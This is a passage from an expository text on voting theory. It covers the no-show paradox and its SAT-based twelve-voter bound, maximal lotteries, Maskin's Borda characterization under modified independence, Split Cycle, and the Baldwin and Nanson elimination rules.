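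Scoring rules that give more points to higher places avoid the paradox if they break ties by a fixed order of the alternatives. An extra ballot can change the winner from x to y only if it gives y more points than x, so the new voter must prefer y to x.

Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet-consistent rule that always selects a single winner satisfies participation if there are at least four alternatives and 25 voters. The theorem assumes neither anonymity nor neutrality. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found a proof that needs only twelve voters. Participation implies that a winner must keep winning when voters who rank it first join and when voters who rank it last leave, and the proof uses both facts repeatedly.

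Ten voters cast the ballots 2 abdc, 3 bdca, 3 cabd and 2 dcab. Exchanging a with d and b with c gives the same ballots, so an argument that assumes a or b wins also applies, with the letters exchanged, when c or d wins.

1. Two voters with abcd join. Alternatives a and b are their top two, so one of these must still win.
2. Suppose a wins among the twelve. Two voters with bdca leave and one with acdb joins. Alternative a must still win.
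3. Suppose instead that b wins among the twelve. One voter with dcab leaves, and b must still win. Two voters with cabd then leave. The winner must now be b or d, because if it were c or a, these voters would have done better to stay away from the start.
4. If the winner is b, two voters with badc join, and b must still win.
5. If the winner is d, one voter with abcd leaves and three with dcba join, and d must still win.

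Steps 2, 4 and 5 each end with eleven voters and a contradiction:

| Step | Ballots | Participation requires | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 abcd, 2 abdc, 1 acdb, 1 bdca, 3 cabd, 2 dcab | a | c, by 6 to 5 against each rival |
| 4 | 2 abcd, 2 abdc, 2 badc, 3 bdca, 1 cabd, 1 dcab | b | a, by 6 to 5 against b and c, 7 to 4 against d |
| 5 | 1 abcd, 2 abdc, 3 bdca, 1 cabd, 1 dcab, 3 dcba | d | b, by 6 to 5 against a and c, 7 to 4 against d |

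If there are more than four alternatives, the extra ones can go at the bottom of every ballot, where the two axioms prevent them from winning.

### Finding the threshold by computer

Brandt and colleagues translated the question into propositional logic to find the smallest number of voters at which the impossibility holds. For each profile and each alternative, they defined a variable that is true if that alternative wins in that profile. Logical clauses require that each profile has exactly one winner, that the Condorcet winner wins whenever there is one, and that no voter gains by abstaining. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make every clause true, then either finds a rule or establishes that there is none.

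Four alternatives have 24 rankings, so twelve voters can produce 24¹² profiles, about 37 quadrillion, which is far too many for the solver. Brandt and colleagues therefore began with rules whose outcome depends only on the margins. For up to eleven voters, the solver found such a rule that satisfies both axioms, which proves that they are compatible in that range. The rule is a table that assigns a winner to each of 1,204,215 patterns of margins, and another program can check it entry by entry. In 99.8% of the patterns, the rule's choice is also a winner under the minimax rule, which elects the alternative whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Brandt and colleagues had no description of the rule shorter than the table.

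For twelve voters, the solver found a contradiction, but it excluded only rules that use no information beyond the margins. Brandt and colleagues extracted a small set of clauses that already contradicted each other. The resulting proof used only ten of the 24 rankings, and all its profiles contained the ballots abdc, bdca, cabd and dcab. They then had the solver search for any rule, whether or not it relied only on margins, on the much smaller collection of profiles with these features. There was none, and the clauses that produced this second contradiction gave the proof above. Readers can check that proof by hand, so the impossibility doesn't depend on trusting the software.

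The same method gave thresholds for narrower classes of rules and for rules that allow ties. In the last two rows of the table, participation depends on how voters compare sets of winners.

| Rules, with four alternatives | Participation fails from |
|---|---|
| Rules that always elect the top of some Kemeny ranking | 4 voters |
| Rules that always elect a minimax winner | 7 voters |
| All Condorcet-consistent rules with a single winner | 12 voters |
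| Condorcet-consistent rules with ties, if voters judge a tie by its worst member | 14 voters |
| Condorcet-consistent rules with ties, if voters judge a tie by its best member | 17 voters |

With five alternatives there are 120 rankings, too many for the search, so the impossibility might begin with fewer voters there.

With three alternatives the conflict disappears. Moulin showed that minimax satisfies participation in this case if a fixed order breaks ties. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, proved that every Condorcet-consistent rule that avoids the paradox, and whose outcome doesn't change when the electorate is doubled, selects its winners from those of minimax. Even with three alternatives, Condorcet-consistency still conflicts with reinforcement. In their computer search this conflict begins at eight voters, although Brandl and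 Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, cite the published version of the same work for a threshold of nine.

### Maximal lotteries

Reinforcement also conflicts with independence of clones. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proved that no rule that selects sets of winners satisfies both if ties must be rare. If ties can be common, a rule that excludes an alternative only if every voter prefers the same other alternative to it satisfies both, but it rarely picks a single winner. The paper also showed that a rule can satisfy both if its outcome can be a lottery, which assigns each alternative a probability of winning.

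Their rule treats an election as a game. Two players each name an alternative, and the first receives from the second the margin of their alternative over the other. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because the players have the same options. For the nine-voter cycle, the payoffs to the first player are:

| First player's choice | Against a | Against b | Against c |
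|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| b | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| c | 1 | −3 | 0 |

A player who always names the same alternative will lose to an opponent who expects it, so the best strategy is to choose at random with suitable probabilities. A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in this game. If M is the table of margins and p the list of probabilities, p is maximal when

pᵀM ≥ 0,

meaning that the expected margin against every alternative is at least zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery exists. In terms of voting, draw one alternative from p, another from any rival lottery, and a voter at random. The voter is at least as likely to prefer the alternative from p as the reverse.

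In the nine-voter cycle, the expected margins against a, b and c must satisfy

p_c ≥ 5p_b, 5p_a ≥ 3p_c and 3p_b ≥ p_a.

Together these give p_c ≥ 5p_b ≥ (5/3)p_a ≥ p_c. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the inequalities are equalities. This means p_c = 5p_b and p_a = 3p_b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a wins with probability 1/3, b with 1/9 and c with 5/9. As a check, the expected margin is −5/9 + 5/9 = 0 against a, 5/3 − 15/9 = 0 against b, and −1/3 + 3/9 = 0 against c.

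Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Plurality, Borda, Kemeny, minimax and ranked pairs all elect a, but the lottery gives the highest probability to c, which has one of the two lowest Borda scores. Alternative c beats a and loses only to b, which the lottery rarely picks because a beats it so heavily.

If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins with certainty. The maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd. A computer can find one by linear programming, so the rule avoids the computational difficulties of Kemeny's rule. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras described a version of it in 1965, Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984, and economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered it independently.

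### The characterization

A probabilistic rule selects a set of lotteries for each profile, usually with only one member. Brandl and colleagues impose two main axioms:

- Population-consistency: if two electorates both select a lottery, their union selects it too. Reinforcement would add that the union selects no others.
- Composition-consistency: clones do not affect the probabilities of other alternatives, and they divide their joint probability as they would in an election among themselves.

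Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency because combining two electorates adds their margins. If M and N are the margins in the two electorates, and pᵀM and pᵀN are both at least zero, then so is pᵀ(M + N). The nine-voter cycle can illustrate composition-consistency. If c is replaced with three clones that beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, each clone wins with probability 5/27, a third of c's 5/9, while a and b keep their probabilities of 1/3 and 1/9.

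The theorem is that no other probabilistic rule satisfies both axioms, given some background conditions. Among other things, the rule must be continuous, must rarely select more than one lottery, and must select any mixture of two lotteries that it selects. The proof first shows that the axioms force majority rule when there are two alternatives. It then supposes that, for some profile with more alternatives, the rule selects a lottery that isn't maximal. It follows that there is a region of profiles where the rule selects both a lottery that makes a Condorcet winner certain and one that gives several alternatives an equal chance. This contradicts the condition that the rule rarely selects more than one lottery.

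Each of the two axioms excludes rules that the other allows. Random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, satisfies population-consistency and independence of clones but violates composition-consistency. Suppose b and b′ are clones and two voters rank the candidates abb′ and b′ba. Random dictatorship gives a and b′ a probability of 1/2 each and b none. In an election between b and b′ alone, it would give each an equal chance, so composition-consistency requires the clones to split their combined 1/2 equally, with 1/4 each. A rule that computes optimal strategies from the cubes of the margins satisfies composition-consistency but violates population-consistency. Brandl and colleagues give a second characterization, in which independence of clones and Condorcet-consistency replace composition-consistency.

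The original theorem describes a profile by the fraction of voters with each ranking, which makes it hard to compare with results about actual electorates. Brandl and Brandt prove it for finite numbers of voters and with a weaker continuity condition. They also give counterexamples to the theorem when various background conditions are dropped. For example, the rule that selects every lottery in every profile satisfies everything except the condition that limits ties. Their version assumes that repeating the whole electorate does not change the outcome, and it is not known whether this assumption is necessary. The theorem also requires an infinite supply of possible alternatives. With a finite supply of at least four, other rules satisfy the axioms too, though every lottery they select is at least approximately maximal.

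### The nine-voter clash again

Lotteries avoid the earlier clash between reinforcement and Condorcet-consistency because the two groups no longer have an outcome in common. The group of six (2 abc, 2 bca, 2 cab) gives each alternative a probability of 1/3, and the group of three (2 acb, 1 cab) elects a for certain. Population-consistency therefore does not apply, and the merged electorate can elect its Condorcet winner, c, for certain. Under a winner rule, the groups had a in common, because the first group's tie among a, b and c made a an acceptable winner.

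This is a gain in consistency, but it comes from requiring more agreement before the axiom applies, as with Kemeny's rankings. Alternative a could win the draw in the first group, and so win in both groups, yet still lose in the union, where c beats each rival by 5 to 4.

Maximal lotteries also violate full reinforcement in some ties. In the nine-ballot cycle with margins 5, 3 and 1, reversing every ballot reverses every margin but leaves the maximal lottery unchanged. If the original and reversed electorates merge, all pairs tie and every lottery is maximal, but full reinforcement would allow only the lottery that both electorates selected. The two axioms have the same effect when the merged electorate has a unique maximal lottery, as it almost always does.

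### What chance costs

An alternative can become less likely to win because a voter raises it. If eleven voters are split into 5 abc, 2 bca, 3 cab and 1 cba, the margins are again 5, 3 and 1, so a wins with probability 1/3. If the voter with cba switches to cab, a's margin over b rises to 7, and the probabilities become 3/11 for a, 1/11 for b and 7/11 for c. The chance that a wins has fallen from 33% to 27%. The switch hurts b, the only alternative that beats c, so c gains.

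The same example shows how a voter can gain by voting strategically. If the voter's true ranking is cba, ranking b last raises the chance of their favourite from 56% to 64% and lowers the chance of their least favourite. According to Brandl and colleagues, such manipulation is impossible in profiles with a Condorcet winner. Allan Gibbard's 1977 work implies that only a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal chances for the voters, rules out manipulation in every profile and never elects an alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative. Such a rule can give an alternative some chance of winning even when almost everyone prefers another.

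Moulin's problem also arises when rules choose by lottery. One version of participation for lotteries requires that voting never give a voter lower expected utility than abstaining, for any utility function that fits their ranking. With four or more alternatives, no Condorcet-consistent lottery rule satisfies this once there are at least twelve voters, the same threshold as for single-winner rules. Weaker versions, which allow cases where the voter can't compare the two lotteries, are compatible with Condorcet-consistency.

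The more basic objection is to chance itself. In the nine-voter cycle, b has one chance in nine of winning, although seven of the nine voters prefer a to b. If b wins the draw, a supporter of a could reasonably complain that nothing in the ballots justified the result. The reply is that a majority would also prefer another candidate to any winner chosen with certainty. If a were chosen, for example, five of the nine would prefer c. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery for the American presidency would be highly controversial, and that many would see it as a failure of deliberative democracy.

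They defend the rule partly on the grounds that it rarely uses chance. It randomizes only if there is no Condorcet winner, and a survey of 37 empirical studies concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. Cycles become more likely as the number of alternatives grows. In one simulation with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three alternatives but only 59% with fifty. When the rule does randomize, the lottery usually involves few alternatives, on average fewer than four in simulations with up to thirty. Some use of chance is also hard to avoid in a two-way tie, as discussed under May's theorem.

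Voters who dislike risk may reject a lottery for a single important decision but accept one for frequent small ones, such as where a group of colleagues has lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. Over many lunches, the nine voters would eat at c about five days in nine, without voting again each day. The probabilities can also represent shares of time or money, in which case no lottery is needed.

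Brandl and colleagues quote two earlier opinions on using maximal lotteries in public elections. In 2010, Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen recommended the method for practical use and thought it probably easier to implement than instant-runoff voting. In 1992, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover had argued that it is unquestionably fair, but doubted whether a society would accept so much reliance on chance. They pointed out that ancient Athenians chose officials by lot. This precedent shows that a public can accept random selection, but the Athenians knew in advance that they would be drawing lots, whereas voters using maximal lotteries would learn only after the count whether a candidate had won outright or a draw was needed.

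## 2020 to 2026: weaker versions of Arrow's independence condition

Young's local independence, which applies only to alternatives adjacent in the collective ranking, was an early attempt to keep part of IIA. Since 2020, several authors have weakened IIA in other ways and asked which rules become possible. One weakening leads to the Borda rule and another to Split Cycle, which is Condorcet-consistent. The authors disagree about what should affect how a rule compares two alternatives, besides how voters order those two.

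### Spoilers and strength of preference

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2025) thinks the best argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers. His example is based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 25% rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third, and 35% rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third. Under plurality, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win with 60%. No voter would have changed their order of Kasich and Trump, so IIA forbids the winner from changing from Trump to Kasich.

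But IIA also stops a rule from taking account of how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. Maskin illustrates this with two profiles:

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 45% xzy, 55% yxz | 45% xyz, 55% yxz |
| Borda scores of x, y, z per 100 voters | 145, 110, 45 | 145, 155, 0 |
| Borda ranking | xyz | yxz |

The only change is that 45% of the voters move z from between x and y to below both. Borda then reverses its ranking of x and y, which violates IIA. Maskin thinks the reversal is reasonable. No voter ranks z first, so z cannot split the vote, and its position may be evidence that the 45% prefer x to y more strongly in the first profile than in the second.

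Maskin therefore proposes modified IIA. The collective ranking of x and y must be the same in two profiles if every voter ranks x and y in the same order in both and places the same number of alternatives between them. Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump in the primary example, so modified IIA still excludes plurality. It also excludes runoffs. If Rubio has 35% and Kasich 25%, Trump beats Rubio in the second round, but if Rubio's supporters put Rubio last, Kasich wins outright. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) traces the condition to Donald Saari, who proposed it in the 1990s. Maskin's earlier version (2020) was weaker because it applied only if the same alternatives, not just the same number, stood between x and y.

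Maskin supports the condition with an argument about probability. An observer sees only a voter's ranking and, apart from that ranking, has no reason to expect higher utility from one alternative than from another. Suppose the voter's utilities for x, y and z are 10, 9 and 0 in some order. The utilities of x and y differ by 10 if z is ranked between them, by 9 if z is above both, and by 1 if z is below both. For any three numbers, the difference is largest when z is in the middle. Each assignment of the numbers is equally likely, so the expected difference is also largest then. The observer cannot tell whether the expected difference is larger when z is above both or below both, because that depends on how utilities are distributed.

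Maskin sees no way to check voters' answers if they are asked directly for their utilities. Offering someone a choice between x and y shows which they prefer, but no comparable test shows how much they prefer it. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two alternatives.

### Maskin's theorem

Maskin treats the electorate as a continuum, so only the fraction of voters with each ranking matters. He proves that the Borda ranking is the only social welfare function that satisfies seven conditions:

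- Unrestricted domain.
- Modified IIA.
- Anonymity.
- Neutrality.
- Positive responsiveness: for each pair of alternatives, extra support never hurts and breaks any tie.
- Ranking consistency: if several separate electorates all produce the same strict ranking, the alternative at the top of that ranking is also alone at the top for their union.
- Continuity: if x ranks at least as high as y in a sequence of profiles that approaches some limit, it also does so at the limit.

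Arrow's other two conditions, Pareto and non-dictatorship, follow from these. Ranking consistency is much weaker than reinforcement. Kemeny and instant-runoff voting satisfy it, as do minimax and ranked pairs when there are three alternatives. Maskin knows of no rule in actual use that fails it.

The proof is short if every ballot is one of Condorcet's three, abc, bca or cab, and the nine-voter cycle (4 abc, 2 bca, 3 cab) illustrates it. In a balanced profile, with three voters for each ranking, anonymity and neutrality force a three-way tie. Three voters rank c above b in both profiles, so modified IIA requires b and c to tie in the cycle too. Only two voters in the cycle rank b above a, one fewer than in the balanced profile, so positive responsiveness puts a above b. Four voters rank a above c, one more than in the balanced profile, so a is also above c. Candidate a therefore wins, with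 b and c tied, which matches the Borda scores of 11, 8 and 8.

On these ballots, the order of two alternatives determines how many others are ranked between them, so modified IIA is no weaker than IIA. Borda therefore satisfies IIA on the kind of ballots that produce majority cycles.

For other ballots with three alternatives, the proof has three more steps.

1. By anonymity and modified IIA, the comparison of x and y depends on four fractions. Write b₂ and b₁ for the fractions of voters who rank x two places and one place above y, and b₋₂ and b₋₁ for those who rank y two places and one place above x. Borda ties x and y when 2b₂ + b₁ = b₋₁ + 2b₋₂.
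2. Symmetry forces a tie in four simple profiles: Condorcet's three ballots, their reversals, an equal split between xzy and yzx, and an equal split between xyz and zyx. The four fractions of any Borda tie are a weighted average of those in these profiles. Maskin changes a few ballots in each simple profile so that all of them produce the same strict ranking with x at the top. By ranking consistency, x also comes first when they merge. Similar changes put y first. As the changes shrink to nothing, continuity leaves only a tie.
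3. Every Borda tie is therefore a tie under the rule. Starting from a tie, positive responsiveness puts x ahead whenever voters raise it, so the rule agrees with Borda everywhere else too.

Maskin also gives a rule that violates each condition while satisfying the other six:

| Condition dropped | A rule that satisfies the others |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Pairwise majority, on profiles without cycles |
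| Modified IIA | Instant-runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Borda with more weight for some voters |
| Neutrality | Borda with an extra point on every ballot for one alternative |
| Positive responsiveness | A tie among all the alternatives in every profile |
| Ranking consistency | A rule devised by Gabriel Gendler for three alternatives |
| Continuity | Borda, except that the rule breaks certain ties |

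### Non-Borda rules and finite electorates

Gendler's rule places x above y if

(6 + b₂ + b₋₁)(2b₂ − b₋₁) + (6 + b₁ + b₋₂)(b₁ − 2b₋₂) > 0.

This would be the Borda rule if the first factor were the same in both products. Suppose that of twelve voters, three rank the alternatives xzy, five yzx, two xyz and two zxy. Each alternative has 12 Borda points, but no symmetry of the profile forces a tie. For x against y, the expression above equals −1/4, so Gendler's rule ranks y above x. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the ranking yzx.

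Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) constructs further rules of this kind for three alternatives, both for infinite electorates and for large enough finite ones. They satisfy unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and a weaker positive responsiveness, under which extra support never hurts an alternative but need not break a tie. The rules do not contradict Maskin's theorem, which also assumes ranking consistency, a condition that nearly every familiar rule satisfies. They show that modified IIA and May's axioms do not single out Borda without this condition.

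The exceptions largely disappear when voters can cast only Condorcet's three ballots. Gendler proves that modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality then leave only Borda rules in a finite electorate, even without positive responsiveness. Infinite electorates allow other rules, whose construction relies on the axiom of choice, but requiring the rule to be measurable excludes them.

Maskin's proof relies on a continuum of voters to ensure that ties exist. Ten voters, for example, can't divide equally among Condorcet's three ballots. He left open whether the theorem holds for finite electorates. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) shows that it does, replacing continuity with an axiom that the outcome should not be overly sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

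### Whether the alternatives in between measure intensity

With three alternatives, Borda gives twice as much weight to a preference for first place over third as to a preference between neighbours. This is right on average, because the difference in utility between first and third place is the sum of the two differences between neighbours. But those two may be unequal. If voters typically care a lot about their favourite and little about the rest, a rule that gives first place a larger lead over second would reflect their preferences better. Modified IIA excludes such a rule, since it treats neighbours at the top and bottom of a ballot alike. The condition therefore suits a group that adopts a rule before knowing what it will vote on, which is the situation Maskin has in mind.

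Even then, the alternatives may not be a random selection, because a party can nominate a copy of y. If voters rank the copy just above y, those who prefer x to both now have one more alternative between x and y, but they don't prefer x to y any more strongly.

Voters can also rank alternatives between x and y for strategic reasons, as Holliday and Pacuit point out. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives xabcy and three rank them yxabc. Borda elects x by 13 points to 12, although most voters rank y first. If the first voter's true ranking is xyabc, y would have won by 15 to 13 had that voter voted honestly.

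Another difficulty is that the probability argument compares utility differences within one voter, while an election has to weigh voters against each other. Under Borda, one voter who ranks x two places above y offsets two voters who rank y one place above x. Maskin acknowledges that this is a comparison between people, and observes that none of his axioms refers to such comparisons, which arise only when the axioms are combined. The number of alternatives ranked between x and y therefore seems to be a weak but real indicator of intensity of preference, more convincing for a committee with a fixed list of unrelated projects than for an election in which parties choose the candidates.

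### Coherent IIA and Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit begin with the majoritarian principle that a candidate should lose only if another candidate defeats them, and that one candidate should defeat another only if a majority prefers the first. Instant-runoff voting violated this principle in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Bob Kiss won, although majorities preferred Andy Montroll to Kiss and to every other candidate. Montroll would have won if the Republican, Kurt Wright, had not run.

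A rule in Holliday and Pacuit's sense only determines which alternatives defeat which others, and the undefeated ones win. This relaxes Arrow's requirement that the result be a complete and transitive ranking, but they argue that IIA has to be relaxed as well. Suppose three voters have the ballots abc, bac and cab. The majority ranking is abc, so a should defeat b. If the second voter changes bac to bca, the ballots form Condorcet's cycle. Nobody has changed their order of a and b, so IIA requires that a still defeat b. But the three alternatives are now symmetric, so if a defeats b, then b defeats c and c defeats a, which leaves no winner.

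John Patty and Elizabeth Penn had defended IIA by proving it equivalent to a condition that sounds modest. Under this condition, if one voter swaps two adjacent candidates on their ballot, the result may change only for that pair. The example is also a counterexample to this condition, since the second voter swapped only a and c. Holliday and Pacuit compare defeat to being tall, which depends on who is being compared. Similarly, a majority for a over b can be enough for a to defeat b when the majorities are coherent, but not when they form a cycle.

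Their six axioms allow the sets of voters and candidates to vary:

1. Anonymity and neutrality.
2. Availability: at least one candidate is undefeated.
3. Homogeneity: if x defeats y, it still does so after every voter is joined by a voter with the same ballot.
4. Monotonicity: if x defeats y, it still does so after a voter moves x up one place. The proof needs this only for two candidates.
5. Neutral reversal: adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings does not change which candidates defeat which others.
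6. Coherent IIA: suppose x defeats y in one profile, and every voter ranks x and y in the same order in another. Then x defeats y there too, provided that the second profile's margins can be obtained from the first's by removing other candidates and by reducing or eliminating margins between pairs other than x and y.

Coherent IIA preserves a defeat only under changes that cannot create or strengthen a majority cycle. So if x defeats y in an election with other candidates, x must also defeat y in an election between the two alone. Anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity then imply that a majority prefers x to y.

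Split Cycle finds the majorities with the smallest margin in each majority cycle, discards them all together, and counts every remaining majority as a defeat. The nine-voter cycle has margins of 5, 3 and 1, so the rule discards the majority of 1 for c over a. Alternative a then defeats b, b defeats c, and a wins because nothing defeats it.

The axioms imply that c cannot defeat a here. Suppose c did defeat a, and replace the nine ballots with Condorcet's three ballots plus three abc and three cba ballots. The voters still prefer c to a by 5 to 4, while the margins of 5 and 3 have fallen to 1. By Coherent IIA, c therefore still defeats a. Neutral reversal then allows us to remove the three pairs of opposite ballots. But if c defeats a on Condorcet's three ballots, then a defeats b and b defeats c, which violates availability.

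A similar argument excludes every defeat that does not occur under Split Cycle. For longer cycles, the proof uses homogeneity, which allows it to double the electorate without changing the defeats. In a balanced cycle of four alternatives, for example, those on opposite sides must tie, which is impossible with an odd number of voters unless the electorate is doubled first.

The six axioms limit which defeats a rule may recognize but do not require it to recognize any, so a rule under which no candidate ever defeats another satisfies all of them. Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle recognizes every defeat recognized by any rule that satisfies the axioms. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, a later paper they wrote with Yifeng Ding, singles out the rule completely by adding two axioms. Coherent Defeat requires any majority that is not part of a cycle to count as a defeat.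 Positive Involvement in Defeat requires, roughly, that a new voter who ranks y first cannot cause x to defeat y.

Split Cycle can leave several winners even when no two margins are equal. Suppose a beats c by 7 and d by 1, b beats a by 3, c beats b by 5, and d beats b by 9 and c by 11. The weakest majority in the cycle of a, c and b is the one for b over a, and the weakest in the cycle of a, d and b is the one for a over d. Split Cycle discards both, so a and d are both undefeated. Ranked pairs would elect only a, but because it produces a complete ranking, it sometimes places one candidate above another against the majority, as it does with a and c in the nine-voter cycle.

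### The disagreement between Maskin and Split Cycle

With four alternatives, Holliday and Pacuit's objection to IIA also applies to modified IIA. Suppose four voters have the rotating ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, which force a four-way tie. Then the last two voters move c and d below a and b, so that three voters have abcd and one has bcda. No voter has changed the order of a and b or the number of alternatives between them. Modified IIA therefore requires a and b to remain tied, although three of the four voters now rank a first. Both alternatives have a Borda score of 9. Maskin could reply that the bcda voter's preference for b may be three times as strong as each of the others' preferences for a, but that ratio depends entirely on the positions of c and d.

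The two sides also define a spoiler differently. For Maskin, a spoiler changes the winner by moving from the bottom of some ballots to the top. Holliday and Pacuit's condition, immunity to spoilers, is broader. It requires that if a would win without b running, a majority prefers a to b, and b loses, then a still wins when b runs. Borda violates this. If three voters prefer a to c and two prefer c to a, a wins. If b enters and the three voters rank the candidates acb while the two rank them cba, c wins with 7 points to a's 6 and b's 2. Modified IIA permits this because b has come between c and a on two ballots. Split Cycle elects a, the Condorcet winner.

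### Extending May's axioms

Positive responsiveness is the main difficulty in extending May's theorem. Maskin states the condition only for profiles in which every voter ranks x or y first, so that plurality satisfies it, and then uses modified IIA to extend it to all profiles. Holliday and Pacuit consider it much too strong for more than two candidates, because it requires a single vote to break any tie. For two candidates, they replace it with monotonicity, Pareto and half of neutral reversal. If more voters prefer x to y than y to x, removing pairs of opposed voters leaves only voters who prefer x. By Pareto, x then defeats y, and it still does when the pairs are added back.

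In 2019, Sean Horan, Martin Osborne and Remzi Sanver instead kept anonymity, neutrality and a version of positive responsiveness, and added an independence condition from John Nash's theory of bargaining, similar to the one Dasgupta and Maskin used. If x wins alone, this condition requires x to still win when every loser except y is removed. By May's theorem, a majority must then prefer x to y. Since y could be any loser, x is a Condorcet winner. They proved that on profiles with a Condorcet winner, electing it is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. No rule satisfies them on domains more than slightly larger.

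Cycles therefore require different axioms. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, also by Holliday and Pacuit, adds two main conditions to May's: immunity to spoilers and positive involvement, which requires that a winner still win after new voters who rank it first join the electorate. When there are three alternatives, a rule that satisfies these and some weaker conditions, including a form of homogeneity, must choose among the minimax winners.

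In the nine-voter cycle, minimax elects a, whose largest defeat is by 1, compared with 5 for b and 3 for c. Positive involvement helps explain why b cannot win. If two more voters arrive with the ballot bac, a beats b 7 to 4 and beats c 6 to 5, so a becomes the Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet-consistent rule had elected b before, b would now lose because two more voters ranked it first, which violates positive involvement. Excluding c takes a longer argument.

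For three alternatives and an odd number of voters, minimax and Split Cycle always agree. With four alternatives, minimax can elect an alternative that loses to every other one. For example, if a, b and c form a cycle with margins of 3 and each beats d by 1, minimax elects d because its largest defeat is the smallest. Split Cycle excludes d because its defeats are not part of any cycle, and leaves the other three tied.

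### Baldwin and Nanson

Other rules use Borda scores to eliminate alternatives in rounds, recalculating the scores after each round. Joseph Baldwin's rule of 1926 removes the alternatives with the lowest score. Edward Nanson's rule of 1882 removes all those at or below the average score, and a variant, the strict Nanson rule, removes only those below it. Each rule stops when all the remaining alternatives have the same score. In the seven-voter profile (3 abc, 2 bca, 1 bac, 1 cab), the Borda scores of a, b and c are 8, 9 and 4, so all three rules remove c. Alternative a, the Condorcet winner, then beats b by 4 to 3, although it lost to b under Borda.

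When there is no Condorcet winner, the three rules can disagree:

| | Five voters | Eleven voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 2 acb, 1 cba, 2 bac | 5 acb, 2 cba, 4 bac |
| Borda scores of a, b, c | 6, 5, 4 | 14, 10, 9 |
| Average score | 5 | 11 |
| Baldwin | b | b |
| Strict Nanson | b | a |
| Nanson | a | a |

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* derives all three rules from modified versions of Young's axioms for Borda. It keeps neutrality and cancellation, weakens faithfulness so that a lone voter's favourite only has to survive the first round, and adds independence at the bottom, the half of Young's local independence that concerns the alternatives ranked last. Freeman and colleagues had earlier characterized Baldwin using Condorcet-consistency as an axiom, but in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* it follows from the other axioms.

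Condorcet consistency follows because, under the axioms, a rule never removes an alternative with an above-average Borda score, and a Condorcet winner's score is always above average. A rule that did remove alternatives with above-average scores would sometimes remove a Condorcet winner, since for any such alternative, some profile with proportional Borda scores makes it the Condorcet winner. Among the Condorcet-consistent rules that decide each round by Borda scores, Baldwin removes as few alternatives as possible and Nanson as many as possible.

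None of these rules satisfies full reinforcement, as an example from the same paper shows. One electorate has the ballots 4 bac, 4 cba and 4 acb, which give every alternative 12 points and produce a three-way tie. Another has 3 abc, 1 cab and 2 bca. There c has the lowest score and is eliminated, and a then beats b by 4 to 2. Reinforcement would require a to win when the two electorates merge. In the merged electorate, c is again eliminated first, but b then beats a by 10 to 8. The first electorate adds equally to every Borda score, so it doesn't affect which alternative is eliminated, but eight of its twelve voters prefer b to a, which is enough to reverse the result between those two.

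What survives is reinforcement for the alternatives removed in the current round:

- Baldwin satisfies strong bottom consistency. If two electorates would both remove some of the same alternatives, the merged electorate removes exactly those.
- Nanson satisfies only bottom consistency. Alternatives that both electorates would remove are still removed when they merge, but others may be removed too. If both electorates would remove exactly the same alternatives, so does the merged one, and an electorate in which everything ties has no effect on the round.
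- Strict Nanson satisfies bottom consistency and also survival consistency. Alternatives that would survive the round in both electorates survive it in the merged one, unless everything ties.

For example, one voter with the ranking abc and one with bac could join the nine-voter cycle. If the two groups voted separately, Nanson would remove b and c in the cycle and only c for the two new voters. When the groups merge, a, b and c score 14, 11 and 8. The average is 11, so Nanson removes b and c. Baldwin removes only c, as strong bottom consistency requires.

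Strong bottom consistency and the other four axioms characterize Baldwin. The characterization of Nanson replaces cancellation with an axiom that requires the rule to remove any alternative that ties with every other one. For strict Nanson, the corresponding axiom requires the rule to keep such an alternative unless all alternatives tie. The choice between these last two axioms decides the election in the five-voter profile above, although it is hardly a question of principle.

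Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule*, give a simpler proof for Baldwin, though with stronger axioms. Their faithfulness covers a lone voter's whole ranking, and their cancellation requires a tie whenever all Borda scores are equal. A central step shows that the rule cannot remove an alternative x with an above-average score:

1. Suppose it does. Merge all the electorates that result from renaming the other alternatives in every possible way. By strong bottom consistency the rule now removes x alone, and the other alternatives have equal scores.
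2. An electorate in which everyone ranks x first can have these same scores, so the rule removes x alone there too.
3. If every voter in that electorate reverses their ballot, everyone ranks x last, and the rule again removes x alone.
4. Merge the electorates from steps 2 and 3. Strong bottom consistency requires the rule to remove x alone, but all the scores are now equal, so cancellation requires a complete tie.

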